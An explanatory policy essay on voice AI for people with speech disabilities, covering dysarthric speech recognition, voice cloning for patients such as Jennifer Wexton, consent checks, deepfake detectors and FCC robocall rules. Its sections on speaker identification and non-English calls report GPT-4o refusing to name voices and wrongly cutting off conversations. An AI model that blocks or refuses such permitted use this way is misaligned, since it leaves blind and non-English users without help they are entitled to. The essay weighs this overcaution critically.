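With so few people in each group, the order of the conditions is uncertain. The overall improvement is clearer, and it was largest for the people whom software understood least. In a separate analysis of 26 such speakers reading sentences that were new to the system, training cut the character error rate from 52 percent to a still high 31 percent.

Speech recognition software makes more errors on conversation than on commands. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) found that, for people with severe dysarthria, the word error rate was 7.92 percent on commands for a digital assistant and 30.51 percent on spontaneous speech. Someone who can reliably switch on the lights by voice may therefore be unable to hold an open-ended conversation with GPT-Live.

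Even these rates don't show whether the assistant would respond correctly. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "how do you spell exercise". One recogniser wrote "how do you feel exercise", which has one error. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which has two errors, but an assistant could still answer it correctly.

Explaining their condition would not help users much either. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* compared the effects of correct and incorrect clinical descriptions of the speaker on two systems trained to use such descriptions. The correct description made no real difference in one system and only a small difference in the other.

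Speed is no longer a good reason to leave these users out. Nguyen and colleagues' live version ran on ordinary processors, with typical delays of about 0.4 seconds before the first word that it kept and 0.5 seconds after the speaker finished. The researchers still advise using such systems to support human communication partners rather than replace them.

### Keeping a voice after losing speech

People who expect to lose their speech can use voice banking, which means recording themselves while they still speak clearly. Software builds a synthetic version of their voice and later uses it to say whatever they type or select with their eyes. Voice banking once required hours of reading aloud. Apple's Personal Voice needed about 15 minutes of recordings when it appeared in 2023, and by 2025 Apple had cut this to ten phrases.

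Cloning can also help people who never banked their voice. Doctors at Lifespan, a hospital group in Rhode Island, used OpenAI's Voice Engine to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They took the sample from a video she had made for a school project.

Jennifer Wexton, a Democratic congresswoman from Virginia, announced in September 2023 that she had progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that affects movement and speech. As speaking became harder, she used an app that read her typed words in a generic voice. In 2024 ElevenLabs cloned her voice from recordings of her earlier speeches, and on July 25 she used the clone to address the House of Representatives. Six months earlier, someone had used a voice clone made with the same company's software to tell New Hampshire voters to stay at home.

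A generic voice could have delivered the same words to the House, but the cloned voice let Wexton sound like herself again to her colleagues and family.

### Consent checks on cloning

A complete ban on cloning would have denied Wexton this. Consent checks are a better answer, but the usual ones require the person to speak. Someone with slurred speech might fail OpenAI's check because the software mishears a word in the consent recording, or because the recording doesn't match a voice sample made before the illness. Someone who can't speak at all can't make the recording. These problems are inferred from the procedure, and OpenAI has not published failure rates that would show how common they are.

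Lists of prominent people whose voices nobody may clone could have the same effect. Such a list would likely include members of Congress, so Wexton would have needed an exception to clone her own voice.

A service could also let the person consent in writing or with an eye-tracking device, and have a speech therapist or lawyer confirm it. An independent witness matters because a relative or carer may have both old recordings and a motive to misuse them. The provider should pay for the staff time this would take, and should set a deadline for its decision because some people with ALS lose their speech quickly.

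### Detectors, log-ins and approvals

Even a deepfake detector that works perfectly may flag a person who speaks through a device. In the earlier example, 100 of a million calls used a fraudulent clone. Suppose another 500 came from people who use a synthetic voice because of a disability. A detector that catches 95 percent of synthetic speech would flag about 475 of their calls and 95 of the fraudulent ones. Reducing false alarms on human voices wouldn't help these callers.

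The numbers are invented, and the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) only asked about the danger and gave no figures. If phone companies blocked every flagged call, disabled callers would lose access to clinics, employers and friends. Warning the recipient would do less harm, especially if calls from known contacts went through without a warning. Phone companies could also let people register a number they use for synthetic-voice calls, but then callers would have to disclose a disability to get ordinary service.

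Making all AI speech sound robotic would cause a related problem. Schneier and Raghavan want the effect for talking machines, but a device that applied it to every synthetic voice would also have made Wexton, who spoke through one, sound robotic.

Voice log-ins can shut out customers with speech impairments in two ways. After a stroke, a customer's speech may no longer match the recording the bank holds. If the customer uses a clone of their former voice instead, it may match the recording but set off the detector for synthetic speech. Banks should offer these customers another log-in method that gives the same access, rather than send them to a branch. There are no published figures on how often either failure happens to people with speech impairments.

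ChatGPT's on-screen approval is hardest for people who can't see or touch the screen. A blind user can approve with a screen reader if the prompt is properly labelled, and someone who can't use their hands may be able to press a switch or use eye tracking. Developers should test these methods with the people who need them, since none would work if the prompt timed out after a few seconds.

### Saying who is speaking

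GPT-4o almost always refused to identify people by their voices. This protects strangers from surveillance, but a blind person in a meeting may want to know who just spoke, which sighted people can usually see.

An assistant could let people enrol their own voices under their names and store the profiles on the user's phone. This would work for a family or a regular team, but it would help less with new people, whom a blind user is least likely to recognise unaided. For them, the assistant could label voices "the first speaker" and "the second speaker", then add each name once that person has introduced themselves. People could still misuse these labels to track someone, so the assistant should delete them after the meeting unless the speaker agrees to be remembered.

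Both sides' arguments are plausible, but OpenAI's scores measure only how often the model refused, not how often a blind person had a legitimate reason to ask.

### Calls cut off in other languages

OpenAI called the unnecessary disconnections of GPT-4o's non-English conversations "a product quality and usability issue". The disconnections burden users, especially those who can't easily switch to typing.

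The voice classifier's precision, 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, gives only a hint of the difference. The number of false alarms for each correct one is:

false alarms per correct alarm = (1 − precision) / precision

This gives 0.042 in English and 0.053 in other languages, about a quarter more. These figures don't show what share of conversations the system cut off, and the result for one of the other languages could be much worse than their combined figure.

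When OpenAI launched GPT-Live, it said the model might have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in certain languages, but it gave no figures for interrupted calls. OpenAI could publish the rate of wrongful disconnections for each language. It could also make mistakes less disruptive by having the system stop the suspicious audio, return to the preset voice and continue the conversation.

### Deleted recordings

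Deleting audio protects privacy, but developers need recordings of unusual speech to improve recognition. Nguyen and colleagues halved the errors on their test panel with about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people. If ChatGPT's users talk for 10 million hours a week, as assumed earlier, the service handles 950 hours of audio in about a minute.

Keeping everybody's recordings would still be a poor solution. To find the few people with impaired speech among millions of users, a developer would have to infer disability from their voices, and then pay people to transcribe speech that software can't understand. The Speech Accessibility Project gets more useful recordings from volunteers who know what they are contributing to. After misunderstanding a user, an assistant could likewise ask whether they want to donate the clip and correct the transcript.

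Recordings from the user may be especially valuable. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the character error rate was 0.75 percent for sentences that the same people had recorded for training, compared with 5.02 percent for new sentences from people in the training data. The training and test recordings came from the same sessions, so the benefit in daily life is probably smaller. Nguyen and colleagues treat this result as a reason to investigate personal training, not as proof that it works.

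Such training doesn't require sending the provider any audio. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes a system that adapts to one person and runs entirely on hardware that person controls. This removes most of the conflict with privacy for people who can set it up or have someone to help them. A phone maker could do the same for everyone else by building such a system into the phone's settings.

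### The FCC's proposed exemption

The FCC counts AI voices as artificial, so the consent rule for robocalls could apply to a person who can't speak and uses a synthetic voice to call a friend's mobile phone. The FCC had already ruled that a call isn't exempt from the law just because a live person chooses which recorded phrases to play.

The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), written for members of Congress, reads the law more narrowly, saying that a call in a cloned voice is a robocall only if the caller also uses an autodialer, equipment that dials numbers automatically. On that reading, somebody who dials a friend by hand faces no legal risk. On the FCC's reading, an artificial voice is enough to make the call a robocall, so disabled callers who use one do face a legal risk. It isn't known how many people this has deterred from calling.

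In August 2024 the FCC proposed an exemption that would let people with speech or hearing disabilities use AI, or any other technology that helps them communicate, to make phone calls without getting prior consent or following the identification rules for artificial-voice calls. The exemption would not cover advertising or telemarketing. The FCC proposed no limit on the number of calls, because a limit would require people to count their own conversations.

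Callers would not have to prove a disability. The FCC considered requiring proof burdensome and intrusive, and saw no evidence yet that people would abuse the exemption. It also asked whether fraudsters might exploit the exemption and how to prevent that. A fraudster who already ignores the consent rule would gain little from it, so the greater danger is a telemarketer who claims the exemption in court. The advertising ban removes much of that danger. The FCC also had in mind calls where the disabled person is "present and communicating", which would probably exclude an assistant that phones a clinic by itself.

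The law allows the FCC to exempt calls to mobile phones only if the recipient isn't charged for them, but a caller can't know the terms of somebody else's phone plan. The FCC asked whether phone companies could ensure that recipients weren't charged, and whether it could instead define "artificial voice" so that the law didn't cover these calls.

The FCC has not adopted the exemption. The comment period closed on October 25, 2024, and the FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published that August, lists the whole proposal as a long-term action whose next step is "undetermined". Disabled callers can still ask friends and relatives for consent in advance, but it is harder to get consent from a plumber or a prospective employer who answers on a mobile phone.
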